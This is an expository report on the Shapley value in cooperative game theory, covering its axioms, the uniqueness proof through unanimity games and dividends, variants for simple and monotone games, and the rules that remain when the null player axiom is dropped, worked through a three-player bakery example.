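# The uniqueness of the Shapley value, for numerical payoffs and for payoffs in other spaces

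## Coalition games, the Shapley value and the axioms

The Shapley value is a rule for dividing what a group achieves among its members. It belongs to cooperative game theory, the branch of mathematics that studies what people gain by working together and how they might share the gain. Each member receives the average of what they add to the group when they join, taken over all the orders in which the members could join. The American mathematician Lloyd Shapley introduced the rule in *A value for n-person games* (1953). He derived it from three conditions, or axioms, and proved that no other rule meets them. Economists have since used the value to study ownership and exchange, and political scientists use it to measure voting power in committees.

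### Games, coalitions and rules

Let $N$ be a finite set of $n$ players. A coalition is any subset of $N$, including the empty set and $N$ itself. A game is a function $v$ that gives each coalition $S$ a number $v(S)$, the payoff that the members of $S$ can obtain together without the others. The empty coalition gets zero. Much of the literature, including *Advances in Value Theory* (1990), calls $v$ the characteristic function and $v(S)$ the worth of $S$. The game does not describe moves, threats or bargaining. A three-player game is a list of seven numbers, one for each non-empty coalition.

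Here is one such list, with $v(12)$ as shorthand for the payoff of the coalition of players 1 and 2:

$$v(1)=6,\quad v(2)=0,\quad v(3)=0,\quad v(12)=12,\quad v(13)=6,\quad v(23)=0,\quad v(123)=12.$$

Player 1 could be a baker who earns 6 a day alone. Player 2 delivers the bread, which doubles the baker's earnings, but earns nothing without the baker. Player 3 is employed but adds nothing to any group's earnings. Together the three earn 12 a day, and the problem is how to split it.

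The marginal contribution of player $i$ to a coalition $S$ that does not contain $i$ is $v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)$, the amount $i$ adds by joining. The driver adds 6 to the baker alone and 6 to the baker with player 3, but adds nothing to the empty coalition or to player 3 alone, so the driver's contribution depends on who is already in the coalition. A player who adds zero to every coalition, as player 3 does, is called a null player (some texts say "dummy").

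A rule is a function $\varphi$ that assigns a share $\varphi_i(v)$ to each player $i$ in every game $v$ on $N$. Any such rule is also called a "value", hence the name "Shapley value". For the bakery alone, (9, 3, 0), (8, 4, 0) and (6, 6, 0) all look defensible, and the seven numbers that define the game give little ground for choosing among them. Because a rule covers every game, an axiom can restrict it much more tightly by relating the shares in one game to the shares in another.

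### The formula

Suppose the $n$ players enter a room one at a time and each receives their marginal contribution to those already inside. The amount a player receives depends on the order of entry, so the Shapley value averages it over all $n!$ orders, of which there are six for the bakery.

| Order of joining | Player 1 adds | Player 2 adds | Player 3 adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3 | 6 | 6 | 0 |
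| 1, 3, 2 | 6 | 6 | 0 |
| 2, 1, 3 | 12 | 0 | 0 |
| 2, 3, 1 | 12 | 0 | 0 |
| 3, 1, 2 | 6 | 6 | 0 |
| 3, 2, 1 | 12 | 0 | 0 |
| Average | 9 | 3 | 0 |

The Shapley value of this game is therefore (9, 3, 0). Each entrant receives the payoff after it joins minus the payoff before, so every row adds up to $v(N)-v(\emptyset)=12$. The average of the rows then also adds up to 12.

In symbols, write $P_i(\pi)$ for the set of players who come before $i$ in the order $\pi$. Then

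$$\varphi_i(v)=\frac{1}{n!}\sum_{\pi}\bigl[v(P_i(\pi)\cup\{i\})-v(P_i(\pi))\bigr].$$

Many orders give the same term. Player $i$'s contribution depends on who arrived earlier, and the sequence in which they arrived is irrelevant. If the earlier arrivals form the coalition $S$, they could have come in $|S|!$ sequences, and the players after $i$ can follow in $(n-|S|-1)!$ sequences. Collecting equal terms gives the form over coalitions:

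$$\varphi_i(v)=\sum_{S\subseteq N\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\bigl[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\bigr].$$

The fraction is the probability that exactly the members of $S$ precede $i$ in a random order, as Narahari (2012), in *The Shapley Value*, explains. For the baker the weights are 1/3 for the empty coalition, 1/6 for player 2 alone, 1/6 for player 3 alone and 1/3 for both, so the share is

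$$\tfrac13\cdot 6+\tfrac16\cdot 12+\tfrac16\cdot 6+\tfrac13\cdot 12=9.$$

*The "Value of the Game" as a Tool in Theoretical Economics* (Shapley, 1967) describes the value as a player's "expected marginal worth to a coalition formed at random". To form the coalition, we first draw a size between 0 and $n-1$, with all sizes equally likely, and then draw a coalition of that size from the other players. In a game that pays 1 to all three players together and nothing to any smaller coalition, this gives each player 1/3. Weighting all coalitions equally would instead give each player 1/4 and leave 1/4 of the payoff unallocated.

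With more players, a random order is often the quickest way to find the Shapley value. Narahari's notes include a five-player "apex game", in which one big player earns 1 with the help of at least one small player, and the four small players can also earn 1 without the big one. In a random order, the big player is equally likely to be in any of the five positions. The big player adds nothing when first, because no small player has arrived yet, and nothing when fifth, because the four small players already have their 1. In the other three positions the big player adds 1, and so gets a share of 3/5. The small players are interchangeable, so they split the remaining 2/5 equally and get 1/10 each.

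### What Shapley wanted the value for

Shapley's 1953 paper is less about fair division than its later reputation suggests. Game theory assumes that players can assign a utility to every prospect that a play might lead to, including the prospect of having to play another game. *A value for n-person games* argues that until the theory can value that prospect, it can handle only fairly simple situations, in which games do not depend on other games. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, who founded the theory, had not solved this problem for what they called "essential" games, in which the players gain something by cooperating that they could not get separately. The bakery is an essential game because the three earn 12 together and 6 in total if each works alone.

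On Shapley's reading, the 9 is the value of being about to play as the baker, before anyone knows how the bargaining will turn out. The driver's position is worth 3 and the third player's is worth 0. Roth (1988), in *Introduction to the Shapley value*, likewise describes the aim as evaluating numerically the value of playing a game.

Shapley explicitly adopted three assumptions from von Neumann and Morgenstern: utility is objective and transferable between players, games are cooperative, and the function $v$ adequately describes a game. The first assumption makes a payoff a number on a scale common to all players, so 12 can be split into 9 and 3 without loss.

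### The three axioms of 1953

The axioms below use this report's notation and differ only slightly from the versions in Narahari's notes and in Christiansen (2023), *Axiomatic characterization of pointwise Shapley decompositions*.

1. Symmetry. Renaming the players renames the shares and changes nothing else. If $\pi$ is a permutation of the players and $v\circ\pi$ is the game that pays $v(\pi(S))$ to each coalition $S$, then $\varphi_i(v\circ\pi)=\varphi_{\pi(i)}(v)$.
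2. The carrier axiom. A set $T$ of players is a carrier of $v$ if $v(S)=v(S\cap T)$ for every coalition $S$, so that only the members of $T$ in a coalition affect its payoff. The members of any carrier share its whole payoff: $\sum_{i\in T}\varphi_i(v)=v(T)$.
3. Additivity. If $v+w$ is the game that pays each coalition $v(S)+w(S)$, then $\varphi(v+w)=\varphi(v)+\varphi(w)$.

The bakery has two carriers. The full set of players is a carrier in every game, and the baker and driver form another because removing player 3 from any coalition does not change its payoff. The baker alone is not a carrier, since $v(12)=12$ while $v(1)=6$. By the carrier axiom, the shares of players 1 and 2 add up to 12, and so do the shares of all three players, so player 3 gets zero.

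Additivity is the axiom that relates different games to each other, and readers who think of the value as a fair split tend to find it the hardest to motivate. Narahari states it in a weighted form and illustrates it with a cricket match. Let $v$ be the game that the team faces after winning the toss, $w$ the game after losing it, and $p$ the chance of winning it. Under the axiom, a player's share in the averaged game $pv+(1-p)w$ equals the same weighted average of the player's shares in $v$ and $w$. Someone who treats $\varphi_i$ as the worth of the prospect of playing a game, as Shapley did, and who values uncertain prospects at their expected utility, has good reason to accept this, and more reason than someone who is dividing a fixed sum after the event.

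### The modern list of four

Most textbooks now give four axioms.

- Efficiency: the shares add up to $v(N)$, the payoff of all players together.
- Symmetry: if $v(S\cup\{i\})=v(S\cup\{j\})$ for every coalition $S$ that contains neither $i$ nor $j$, then $i$ and $j$ get equal shares.
- Null player: a player who adds nothing to any coalition gets zero.
- Linearity: $\varphi(av+bw)=a\varphi(v)+b\varphi(w)$ for all games $v,w$ and all numbers $a,b$.

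The most important change is that efficiency and the null player axiom have replaced the carrier axiom. Christiansen gives a short proof that the two versions are equivalent.

The carrier axiom implies efficiency and gives every null player a share of zero. The set $N$ is a carrier of every game, because $S\cap N=S$ for every coalition $S$, so the shares of all players add up to $v(N)$, which is efficiency. If $i$ is a null player, removing $i$ from a coalition never changes its payoff. The set $N\setminus\{i\}$ is therefore also a carrier, and the shares of its members add up to $v(N\setminus\{i\})=v(N)$. Since the shares have the same total with and without $i$, $\varphi_i(v)=0$.

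For the other direction, assume efficiency and the null player axiom, and let $T$ be a carrier of $v$. Any player $i$ outside $T$ is null, since

$$v(S\cup\{i\})=v((S\cup\{i\})\cap T)=v(S\cap T)=v(S).$$

Everyone outside $T$ therefore gets zero. By efficiency, the members of $T$ together get $v(N)=v(N\cap T)=v(T)$, as the carrier axiom requires. Both halves of the argument apply to one game at a time and use neither symmetry nor additivity.

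Because of this split, the word "efficiency" now has two meanings. Sobolev's entry *Shapley value* in the *Encyclopedia of Mathematics* correctly states that only the Shapley value satisfies efficiency, symmetry and linearity, but it uses "efficiency" for the whole carrier axiom. With the modern meanings of the three names, the statement is false, because equal division, which gives every player $v(N)/n$, also satisfies all three axioms. Equal division would give player 3 a third of the bakery's income. From here on, efficiency means only that the shares add up to $v(N)$.

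The other two differences are smaller. Shapley's symmetry axiom implies the modern one, because if $i$ and $j$ add the same amount to every coalition containing neither of them, then swapping their names leaves the game unchanged, so their shares must be equal. The converse fails. For example, a rule that splits $v(N)$ equally whenever some two players are interchangeable, and otherwise gives everything to player 1, satisfies the modern axiom but violates Shapley's, since it depends on which player is labelled 1. The modern axiom is still enough for the uniqueness theorem.

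Linearity is slightly stronger than additivity. Additivity alone implies that multiplying a game by a rational number multiplies the shares by the same number, so doubling a game doubles the shares. It does not imply this for irrational numbers, but additivity together with the other axioms does, so Shapley did not need to assume linearity.

### The uniqueness theorem

Shapley proved that exactly one rule, the average of marginal contributions given above, satisfies symmetry, the carrier axiom and additivity. By the equivalence just proved, the same holds for efficiency, symmetry, the null player axiom and linearity. Shapley also required games to be superadditive, meaning that two coalitions with no member in common never lose by merging: $v(S\cup T)\ge v(S)+v(T)$. The bakery meets this condition, but Christiansen points out that uniqueness does not depend on it, and the theorem holds for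 all games on $N$.

Applied to the bakery game alone, the axioms do not determine the shares. Efficiency and the null player axiom give $\varphi_3=0$ and $\varphi_1+\varphi_2=12$. Symmetry adds no constraint because no two of the three players are interchangeable, since the driver adds 6 to the baker and player 3 adds nothing. Any division of the 12 between baker and driver therefore remains possible. Additivity leads to the shares 9 and 3 by letting the proof split the bakery game into simpler games where the other axioms do determine the shares.

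Roth notes that later authors derived the same rule from assumptions that look quite different, and that relaxing some of the assumptions produces families of related rules. Other work, such as Aumann and Shapley's *Values of Non-Atomic Games, Part I* (1968), changed the games. Aumann and Shapley studied games with infinitely many players, none of them individually significant, and again based the value on axioms such as symmetry and linearity.

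### Payoffs that are not numbers

Another way to change the games is to keep the players and replace the payoffs. The formula subtracts one payoff from another, adds up the differences and divides by $n!$. The axioms also need addition, to total the shares and to sum two games, and the null player axiom needs a zero. Real numbers have all of these, so it is easy to miss how much the theorem depends on them.

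Christiansen wants to split a function $F$ of several real variables into one part for each variable. The players are the variables, and a coalition's payoff is what remains of $F$ when all the variables outside the coalition are set to zero. Each payoff is therefore a function rather than a number. The usual practice is to apply the Shapley value separately at each input point. This works as a calculation, but it treats each point as a separate game and ignores any structure that $F$ has as a whole, such as continuity. Christiansen uses nine axioms to justify the same formula for whole functions.

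Functions can be added and subtracted like numbers, but the difference between two probability distributions is not a probability distribution. For example, subtracting one forecast of rain, snow and sunshine from a different one always gives some negative entries. For compass bearings, even averaging can fail, since the arithmetic mean of 350 and 10 degrees is 180, which is almost opposite to both. For payoffs like these, does an average of marginal contributions still make sense, and if so, is it still the only rule that satisfies the axioms?

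## The proof that the axioms leave only one rule

Whether the uniqueness theorem holds for payoffs in other spaces depends on how its proof uses payoffs. The proof splits any game into very simple ones. In each simple game, efficiency, symmetry and the null player axiom determine the shares, and additivity then combines them. So at most one rule can satisfy the axioms, and it remains to check that the average of marginal contributions does.

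### Splitting a game into unanimity games

For each non-empty coalition $T$, the unanimity game $u_T$ pays 1 to every coalition that contains all of $T$ and 0 to every other coalition. Three players have seven unanimity games, one for each non-empty coalition. With payoffs in the order $1, 2, 3, 12, 13, 23, 123$, some of them are

$$u_{1}=(1,0,0,1,1,0,1),\qquad u_{12}=(0,0,0,1,0,0,1),\qquad u_{123}=(0,0,0,0,0,0,1).$$

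A game on $n$ players is a list of $2^n-1$ numbers, so the games form a vector space of dimension $2^n-1$. There are also $2^n-1$ unanimity games, so they form a basis if they are linearly independent. Narahari proves their independence by contradiction. Suppose that $\sum_T\lambda_T u_T$ pays zero to every coalition but some coefficient $\lambda_T$ is not zero. Let $S$ be a smallest coalition with $\lambda_S\neq 0$. Since $u_T$ pays 1 to $S$ if $T\subseteq S$ and 0 otherwise, the combined game pays $\sum_{T\subseteq S}\lambda_T$ to $S$. The terms for proper subsets of $S$ are zero because $S$ is smallest, so the sum is $\lambda_S$. But the combined game pays zero to $S$, so $\lambda_S=0$, a contradiction.

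It follows that every game has exactly one expression of the form

$$v=\sum_{\emptyset\neq T\subseteq N} d_T\,u_T.$$

Feys (2026), in *The Geometry of Cooperative Game Solutions*, follows the usual practice of calling the coefficients $d_T$ Harsanyi dividends, after the economist John Harsanyi. To find them, compare the payoffs of a coalition $S$ on both sides, which gives $v(S)=\sum_{T\subseteq S}d_T$. A coalition's payoff is the total of the dividends of all the coalitions inside it, so one can solve for the dividends from the smallest coalitions upwards:

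$$d_T=v(T)-\sum_{\emptyset\neq S\subsetneq T}d_S.$$

A single player's dividend is what that player earns alone. For a pair it is $v(12)-v(1)-v(2)$, the gain from working together. In general, $d_T$ is the part of $v(T)$ that the smaller coalitions inside $T$ do not already account for, and it can be negative. Working through the recursion gives a formula with alternating signs:

$$d_T=\sum_{S\subseteq T}(-1)^{|T|-|S|}\,v(S).$$

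We can verify the formula by summing its right-hand side over all $T\subseteq R$, for any coalition $R$. Each $v(S)$ with $S\subseteq R$ appears once for every $T$ with $S\subseteq T\subseteq R$, and its signs add up to $(1-1)^{|R|-|S|}$, which is 1 if $S=R$ and 0 otherwise. So the sum is $v(R)$.

In the bakery, the baker earns 6 alone and the other two players earn nothing alone, so $d_1=6$ and $d_2=d_3=0$. For the larger coalitions,

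$$d_{12}=12-6=6,\qquad d_{13}=6-6=0,\qquad d_{23}=0,\qquad d_{123}=12-(6+6)=0.$$

Hence $v=6u_1+6u_{12}$. The bakery earns 6 whenever the baker is present and another 6 whenever the baker and the driver are both present.

### The shares in each piece

Let $c$ be any real number, positive or negative, and consider the game $cu_T$. Three of the axioms settle its shares.

Every player outside $T$ gets zero by the null player axiom, because adding such a player to a coalition never changes whether the coalition contains all of $T$.

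By symmetry, all members of $T$ get equal shares. If $i$ and $j$ are two members and $S$ is a coalition with neither of them, then $S\cup\{i\}$ lacks $j$ and $S\cup\{j\}$ lacks $i$, so both coalitions get zero. Therefore $i$ and $j$ are interchangeable.

By efficiency, the shares add up to the payoff of all players together, which is $c$. Each member of $T$ therefore gets $c/|T|$.

The argument uses only the modern symmetry axiom, not Shapley's stronger version about renaming players. Einy and Haimanko, in *Characterization of the Shapley-Shubik Power Index Without the Efficiency Axiom*, remark that the weaker version is enough in most uniqueness theorems that assume efficiency, and that the stronger one matters mainly when there are infinitely many players.

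### Putting the pieces together

Since $v$ is the sum of the games $d_Tu_T$, additivity makes each player's share the sum of that player's shares in those games:

$$\varphi_i(v)=\sum_{T\ni i}\frac{d_T}{|T|}.$$

The rule splits each coalition's dividend equally among its members. For the bakery, $6u_1$ contributes $(6,0,0)$ and $6u_{12}$ contributes $(3,3,0)$. The total is $(9,3,0)$, the same as the average over the six orders of joining.

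We can also count the conditions each axiom imposes. Feys notes that the linear rules on $n$ players form a space of dimension $n(2^n-1)$, because a linear rule can choose any $n$ shares in each of the $2^n-1$ unanimity games. For three players, there are 21 shares to determine. The null player axiom sets nine of them to zero, two in each of the one-player games $u_1,u_2,u_3$ and one in each of the three games for pairs. Symmetry adds five equations, one for each pair and two for $u_{123}$, and efficiency adds seven, one for each game. That makes 21 conditions, as many as there are unknowns.

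The argument adds and subtracts payoffs and divides them only by the whole number $|T|$, so it also works for vector payoffs.

### Why additivity is enough

The modern list of axioms includes linearity, but the proof needs only additivity, because it applies the other three axioms directly to each game $cu_T$. Additivity alone scales shares only by rational numbers, so it could not lead from the shares in $u_T$ to those in $\sqrt2\,u_T$. But in $\sqrt2\,u_T$ the players outside $T$ are null players, the members of $T$ are interchangeable and the payoff of all players together is $\sqrt2$, so each member gets $\sqrt2/|T|$. Scaling then follows, because multiplying a game by $\lambda$ multiplies every dividend by $\lambda$, and therefore every share.

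Without efficiency, the other axioms would allow rules that are not linear. The axiom of choice implies that some functions $f$ satisfy $f(x+y)=f(x)+f(y)$ for all real numbers $x$ and $y$ but do not just multiply by a constant. A rule that gives each player $f$ of their Shapley value satisfies additivity, symmetry and the null player axiom, but it is not linear. Its shares add up to $f(v(N))$, which is not always $v(N)$, so efficiency excludes it.

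Narahari's weighted form of additivity gives linearity by a different argument. If $w$ is the game that pays nothing to anyone, the carrier axiom makes all its shares zero, so the weighted axiom for $pv+(1-p)w$ becomes $\varphi(pv)=p\varphi(v)$ for every $p$ between 0 and 1. This version therefore assumes scaling by irrational numbers.

### Why the rule exists

The argument so far shows that a rule satisfying the axioms must split every dividend equally. But it applied efficiency, symmetry and the null player axiom only to multiples of unanimity games. The axioms must hold in every game, and in principle they could conflict in some of the others. Such conflicts do occur with infinitely many players. Neyman (2001), in *Values of Games with Infinitely Many Players*, explains that no value exists on the space of all games with a continuum of players, so theorists look for smaller spaces on which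 one does.

For finitely many players, the joining-order formula settles the matter.

- Efficiency holds because the contributions in each order add up to $v(N)$, as in the rows of the bakery table, and so does their average.
- The null player axiom holds because a null player's contribution is zero in every order.
- Additivity holds because a player's marginal contribution in $v+w$ is the sum of the contributions in $v$ and in $w$.
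- Symmetry takes slightly more work. Suppose that $i$ and $j$ are interchangeable, and match each order with the one in which $i$ and $j$ swap places. If $i$ comes before $j$ in an order, then $i$ joins some coalition $R$ that contains neither of them, and $j$ joins the same $R$ in the matching order. The two contributions are equal by assumption. If $i$ comes after $j$, then $i$ joins $R\cup\{j\}$ and $j$ joins $R\cup\{i\}$ in the matching order. Both moves end at $R\cup\{i,j\}$, and they start from coalitions with the same payoff, so the contributions are again equal. Averaging over all orders gives $i$ and $j$ the same share.

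The rule therefore exists, and by the uniqueness argument it must agree with the dividend formula. We can also see this directly in the game $u_T$, where a member of $T$ adds 1 exactly when it is the last of $T$ to arrive. In a random order, each member is equally likely to be last, so its average contribution is $1/|T|$.

Both formulas need a payoff for every coalition. *Game Representations and Extensions of the Shapley Value* (2024) notes that the usual formula is undefined when some coalitions are missing from the game, because some marginal contributions then have no meaning.

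### Superadditive games and negative dividends

Shapley's restriction to superadditive games, in which disjoint coalitions never lose by merging, complicates the proof. The game $cu_T$ is superadditive when $c$ is positive, because two disjoint coalitions cannot both contain $T$. When $c$ is negative and $T$ has at least two members, the game is not superadditive, because two disjoint groups that together make up $T$ get nothing separately and a negative amount after merging. A superadditive game can still have negative dividends.

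One of Narahari's examples is a three-player game in which player 1 can obtain 300 with the help of either of the others:

$$v(12)=v(13)=v(123)=300,\qquad v(1)=v(2)=v(3)=v(23)=0.$$

The two pairs that include player 1 have dividends of 300 each. Together they already account for 600, so $d_{123}=300-600=-300$. The game $-300u_{123}$ lies outside Shapley's class, and the axioms do not apply to it. The remedy is to move it to the other side of the equation:

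$$v+300u_{123}=300u_{12}+300u_{13}.$$

Every game here is superadditive, including both sums, so additivity applies to each side. For player 1 it gives $\varphi_1(v)+100=150+150$, and for each of the others $\varphi_i(v)+100=150$. The shares are therefore $(200,50,50)$, and Narahari obtains the same shares from the formula over coalitions. Shapley's proof uses the same step, as a corollary that $\varphi(v-w)=\varphi(v)-\varphi(w)$ if $v$, $w$ and $v-w$ are all superadditive. This lets the proof subtract shares instead of applying the rule to a game with a negative coefficient.

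The same rearrangement works for any class of games that contains every positive multiple of a unanimity game and every sum of games in the class. Monotone games, in which adding members never lowers a coalition's worth, form such a class. Pintér (2015), in *Young's axiomatization of the Shapley value*, points out that Shapley's axioms characterise the value on monotone games but not on strictly monotone games, in which adding members always raises a coalition's worth. A strictly monotone game has no null players, so the null player axiom places no restriction on the rule, and equal division also satisfies all the axioms.

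### Simple games

Uniqueness can therefore fail on a smaller class of games, because an axiom that relates different games then applies to fewer of them. Simple games, in which every payoff is 0 or 1, are an important case. They can represent voting, with payoff 1 for the coalitions that have enough votes to win. Political scientists call the Shapley value of a voting game the Shapley–Shubik power index. It measures how often a player turns a losing coalition into a winning one when players join in random order.

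The sum of two simple games is usually not simple. If player 1 wins alone in $u_1$ and player 2 wins alone in $u_2$, then $u_1+u_2$ pays 2 to the pair. On simple games, additivity therefore applies only when the sum also has payoffs of 0 and 1. Shapley asked whether the axioms could still determine a value on simple games alone, and *On the uniqueness of the Shapley value* (Dubey, 1975) showed that the answer depends on which simple games are allowed.

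If all games with payoffs of 0 and 1 count as simple, then the original axioms are enough. To see why, let $e_S$ be the game that pays 1 to the coalition $S$ and 0 to every other coalition, even those that contain $S$. Then $u_T$ is the sum of the games $e_S$ over all $S$ that contain $T$, and every partial sum is still a simple game. The shares in $e_N=u_N$ are $1/n$ each. With three players, $u_{12}=e_{12}+e_{123}$, so additivity gives

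$$\varphi(e_{12})=\varphi(u_{12})-\varphi(u_{123})=\left(\tfrac12,\tfrac12,0\right)-\left(\tfrac13,\tfrac13,\tfrac13\right)=\left(\tfrac16,\tfrac16,-\tfrac13\right).$$

Player 3 gets a negative share because the other two form a winning coalition that becomes a losing one when player 3 joins. Continuing down to smaller coalitions determines the shares in every $e_S$. Any simple game is the sum of the games $e_S$ over its winning coalitions, so this determines its shares too.

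Real voting rules are normally monotone, since adding supporters to a winning coalition does not make it lose. Dubey found that Shapley's axioms do not specify a unique value on monotone simple games, or on superadditive simple games. If a monotone simple game has a winning coalition, the coalition of all players wins. The sum of two such games therefore pays 2 to all players together and is not simple, so additivity never connects them. The other axioms constrain each game separately, as they did in the bakery example before additivity. In the 300 game with every payoff divided by 300, players 2 and 3 are interchangeable and no player is null. The shares $(\tfrac23,\tfrac16,\tfrac16)$, $(\tfrac13,\tfrac13,\tfrac13)$ and $(1,0,0)$ all satisfy efficiency, symmetry and the null player axiom.

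Dubey restored uniqueness with a variant of additivity that later authors named the transfer axiom. For two simple games $v$ and $w$, let $v\vee w$ be the game in which a coalition wins if it wins in at least one of them, and $v\wedge w$ the game in which it wins only if it wins in both. The axiom is

$$\varphi(v\vee w)+\varphi(v\wedge w)=\varphi(v)+\varphi(w).$$

The payoffs of $v\vee w$ and $v\wedge w$ add up to those of $v$ and $w$, since the larger and the smaller of two numbers have the same sum as the numbers themselves. Additivity on all games therefore implies the transfer axiom, but the transfer axiom involves only simple monotone games.

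It is enough to complete the proof because every monotone simple game with a winning coalition is built from unanimity games. A coalition wins exactly when it contains one of the minimal winning coalitions $T_1,\dots,T_k$, so $v=u_{T_1}\vee\dots\vee u_{T_k}$. Also, $u_S\wedge u_T=u_{S\cup T}$. Applying the transfer axiom repeatedly gives the formula that Einy and Haimanko use:

$$\varphi(v)=\sum_{\emptyset\neq I\subseteq\{1,\dots,k\}}(-1)^{|I|+1}\,\varphi\bigl(u_{\bigcup_{m\in I}T_m}\bigr).$$

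In the scaled-down 300 game, the minimal winning coalitions are 12 and 13. The formula gives $\varphi(u_{12})+\varphi(u_{13})-\varphi(u_{123})=(\tfrac23,\tfrac16,\tfrac16)$, so the axioms allow only the Shapley value. The method also works for superadditive simple games, because no two winning coalitions in such a game are disjoint, and this stays true of the games produced at each step.

The game theorist Malawski objects that the transfer axiom is mathematically convenient but has no natural interpretation. Einy and Haimanko partly answer this with an equivalent version. If reforms of two voting rules turn exactly the same losing coalitions into winning ones, both reforms must change each player's power by the same amount. This version is easier to interpret, but it is still a strong requirement, because the effect of a reform cannot depend on which coalitions could already win. The transfer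 axiom is also useful beyond voting. *Alternative axiomatic characterizations of the Shapley and Banzhaf values* (1995) extends Dubey's approach to all games and shows that additivity can be weakened there without changing the result.

### One game and its subgames

The axioms can determine the Shapley value even on a class of games much smaller than the class of all games. In *Uniqueness of the Shapley Value*, Neyman (1989) fixed a single game $v$ and applied the axioms only to the additive group generated by its subgames, which consists of the games built by adding and subtracting them. The subgame for a coalition $S$ is the game $v_S$ with $v_S(R)=v(R\cap S)$, in which only the members of $S$ affect the payoff. Neyman proved that efficiency, symmetry, the null player axiom and additivity on this group determine the Shapley value of $v$. The theorem also holds with a condition called strong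 positivity in place of additivity.

Dividends show why such a small class is enough. The subgame $v_S$ keeps the dividends of the coalitions inside $S$ and drops the rest, so $v_S=\sum_{T\subseteq S}d_Tu_T$. The alternating formula for dividends then works for whole games:

$$d_Tu_T=\sum_{S\subseteq T}(-1)^{|T|-|S|}\,v_S.$$

Every piece $d_Tu_T$ in the decomposition of $v$ is thus a signed sum of subgames, so it belongs to Neyman's group. The uniqueness proof uses only these pieces and the sums that build $v$ from them. The group need not contain $u_T$ or $\tfrac12d_Tu_T$, so a proof that first found the shares in $u_T$ and then scaled them would not work here.

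For the bakery, the subgame with only the baker is $6u_1$, and the subgame with the baker and the driver is the bakery itself. Their difference is $6u_{12}$, and the group consists of the games $6a\,u_1+6b\,u_{12}$ with integers $a$ and $b$. Neyman's theorem helps someone who doubts that the division of one bakery's income should depend on how a rule treats unrelated games, because it requires only two other games: the baker working alone and the extra income that the baker and driver earn together. The doubter must still accept that the shares in the bakery are the sum of the shares in those two games. Anyone who accepts this and the other three axioms must give the baker 9 and the driver 3.

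## Why linearity, symmetry and efficiency need the null player axiom

Neyman's theorem uses all four axioms, but many summaries of Shapley's result name only linearity, symmetry and efficiency. Equal division and infinitely many other rules also satisfy those three, unless "efficiency" stands for the whole carrier axiom, which includes the null player axiom. Some work on payoffs that are probability distributions also leaves out the null player axiom.

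Equal division is symmetric because everyone gets the same share, and linear because $v(N)/n$ is linear in $v$. For the bakery it gives (4, 4, 4), while the Shapley value gives (9, 3, 0).

We used the null player axiom in the uniqueness proof only to show that players outside $T$ get nothing in the game $cu_T$. We can find every rule that satisfies the other three axioms by repeating the proof without that step.

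### The rules that the three axioms allow

Let $T$ be a coalition with $t$ members, where $t<n$. In $u_T$ the members of $T$ are interchangeable, as before. The outsiders are interchangeable too, because adding any of them to a coalition leaves its payoff unchanged. So each member gets some share $a_T$ and each outsider some share $b_T$. Efficiency ties the two together:

$$t\,a_T+(n-t)\,b_T=1,\qquad\text{so}\qquad a_T=\frac{1-(n-t)\,b_T}{t}.$$

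So far $b_T$ could be a different number for every coalition $T$. Applying symmetry to one unanimity game at a time cannot exclude this, but applying it to the sum of two can. Suppose that $T$ and $T'$ differ by one player, so that $T=R\cup\{i\}$ and $T'=R\cup\{j\}$. In the game $u_T+u_{T'}$, players $i$ and $j$ are interchangeable. If either of them joins a coalition $S$ that contains neither, the new coalition gets 1 if $S$ contains all of $R$, and 0 otherwise. Their shares must therefore be equal. Since $i$ is a member of $T$ and an outsider to $T'$, and $j$ the reverse, additivity gives

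$$a_T+b_{T'}=b_T+a_{T'}.$$

The efficiency equation gives $a_T-b_T=(1-n\,b_T)/t$, and the same holds for $T'$. Hence $b_T=b_{T'}$. We can turn any coalition into any other of the same size by exchanging one player at a time, so the outsider's share depends only on the size $t$, and we write it as $b_t$.

Every choice of the numbers $b_1,\dots,b_{n-1}$ gives a value that is linear, symmetric and efficient. The shares in the unanimity games extend linearly to all games, and the extension is still efficient. For symmetry, suppose that $i$ and $j$ are interchangeable in $v$. By the alternating formula, $R\cup\{i\}$ and $R\cup\{j\}$ then have the same dividend for every $R$ that contains neither player. So $i$ and $j$ receive the same total from these two coalitions, and they also receive equal amounts from every coalition that contains both or neither.

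The three axioms therefore leave $n-1$ free numbers. For three players, the seven unanimity games have 21 unknown shares. Symmetry within each game gives eight equations and efficiency gives seven, which leaves only the outsider's share in each of the six games other than $u_{123}$. By the exchange argument, this share is the same in all three one-player games and the same in all three pair games, so two numbers remain.

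It is convenient to write $\varepsilon_t=n\,b_t$. With $\mathrm{Sh}$ for the Shapley value and $\mathrm{ED}$ for equal division, every rule in the family has the form

$$\varphi(v)=\sum_{\emptyset\neq T\subseteq N}d_T\,\bigl[(1-\varepsilon_t)\,\mathrm{Sh}(u_T)+\varepsilon_t\,\mathrm{ED}(u_T)\bigr].$$

The rule divides a fraction $\varepsilon_t$ of the dividend of each coalition $T$ equally among all the players and the rest equally among the members of $T$. When $T=N$, these are the same players, so no $\varepsilon_n$ is needed.

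The bakery is $6u_1+6u_{12}$, and its shares are

$$\bigl(9-4\varepsilon_1-\varepsilon_2,\;\;3+2\varepsilon_1-\varepsilon_2,\;\;2\varepsilon_1+2\varepsilon_2\bigr).$$

With $\varepsilon_1=1$ and $\varepsilon_2=0$, the rule splits what the baker earns alone equally among all three players, and splits the gain from delivery between the baker and the driver, which gives $(2,2,2)+(3,3,0)=(5,5,2)$. Every division of the 12 occurs for some choice of $\varepsilon_1$ and $\varepsilon_2$, even (0, 0, 12), which comes from $\varepsilon_1=1$ and $\varepsilon_2=5$. So for the bakery, linearity and symmetry don't rule out any division whose shares sum to 12. Some of these rules give player 3 nothing here, such as the one with $\varepsilon_1=1$ and $\varepsilon_2=-1$, which yields (6, 6, 0). But this is only because two payments cancel. In the game $6u_1$ alone, the same rule gives player 3 a share of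 2.

The family can also be described without dividends, based on a formula that *Testing Axioms Against Human Reward Divisions in Cooperative Games* (d'Eon and Larson, 2020) uses for a large class of rules. For any numbers $s_1,\dots,s_{n-1}$, multiplying the payoff of each coalition of size $k$ by $s_k$, leaving $v(N)$ unchanged, and taking the Shapley value of the new game gives a rule in the family. Every rule in the family comes from exactly one choice of the $s_k$. If all the $s_k$ are 1, the rule is the Shapley value of $v$, and if they are all 0, it divides $v(N)$ equally.

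### Mixtures, and how close other rules come to them

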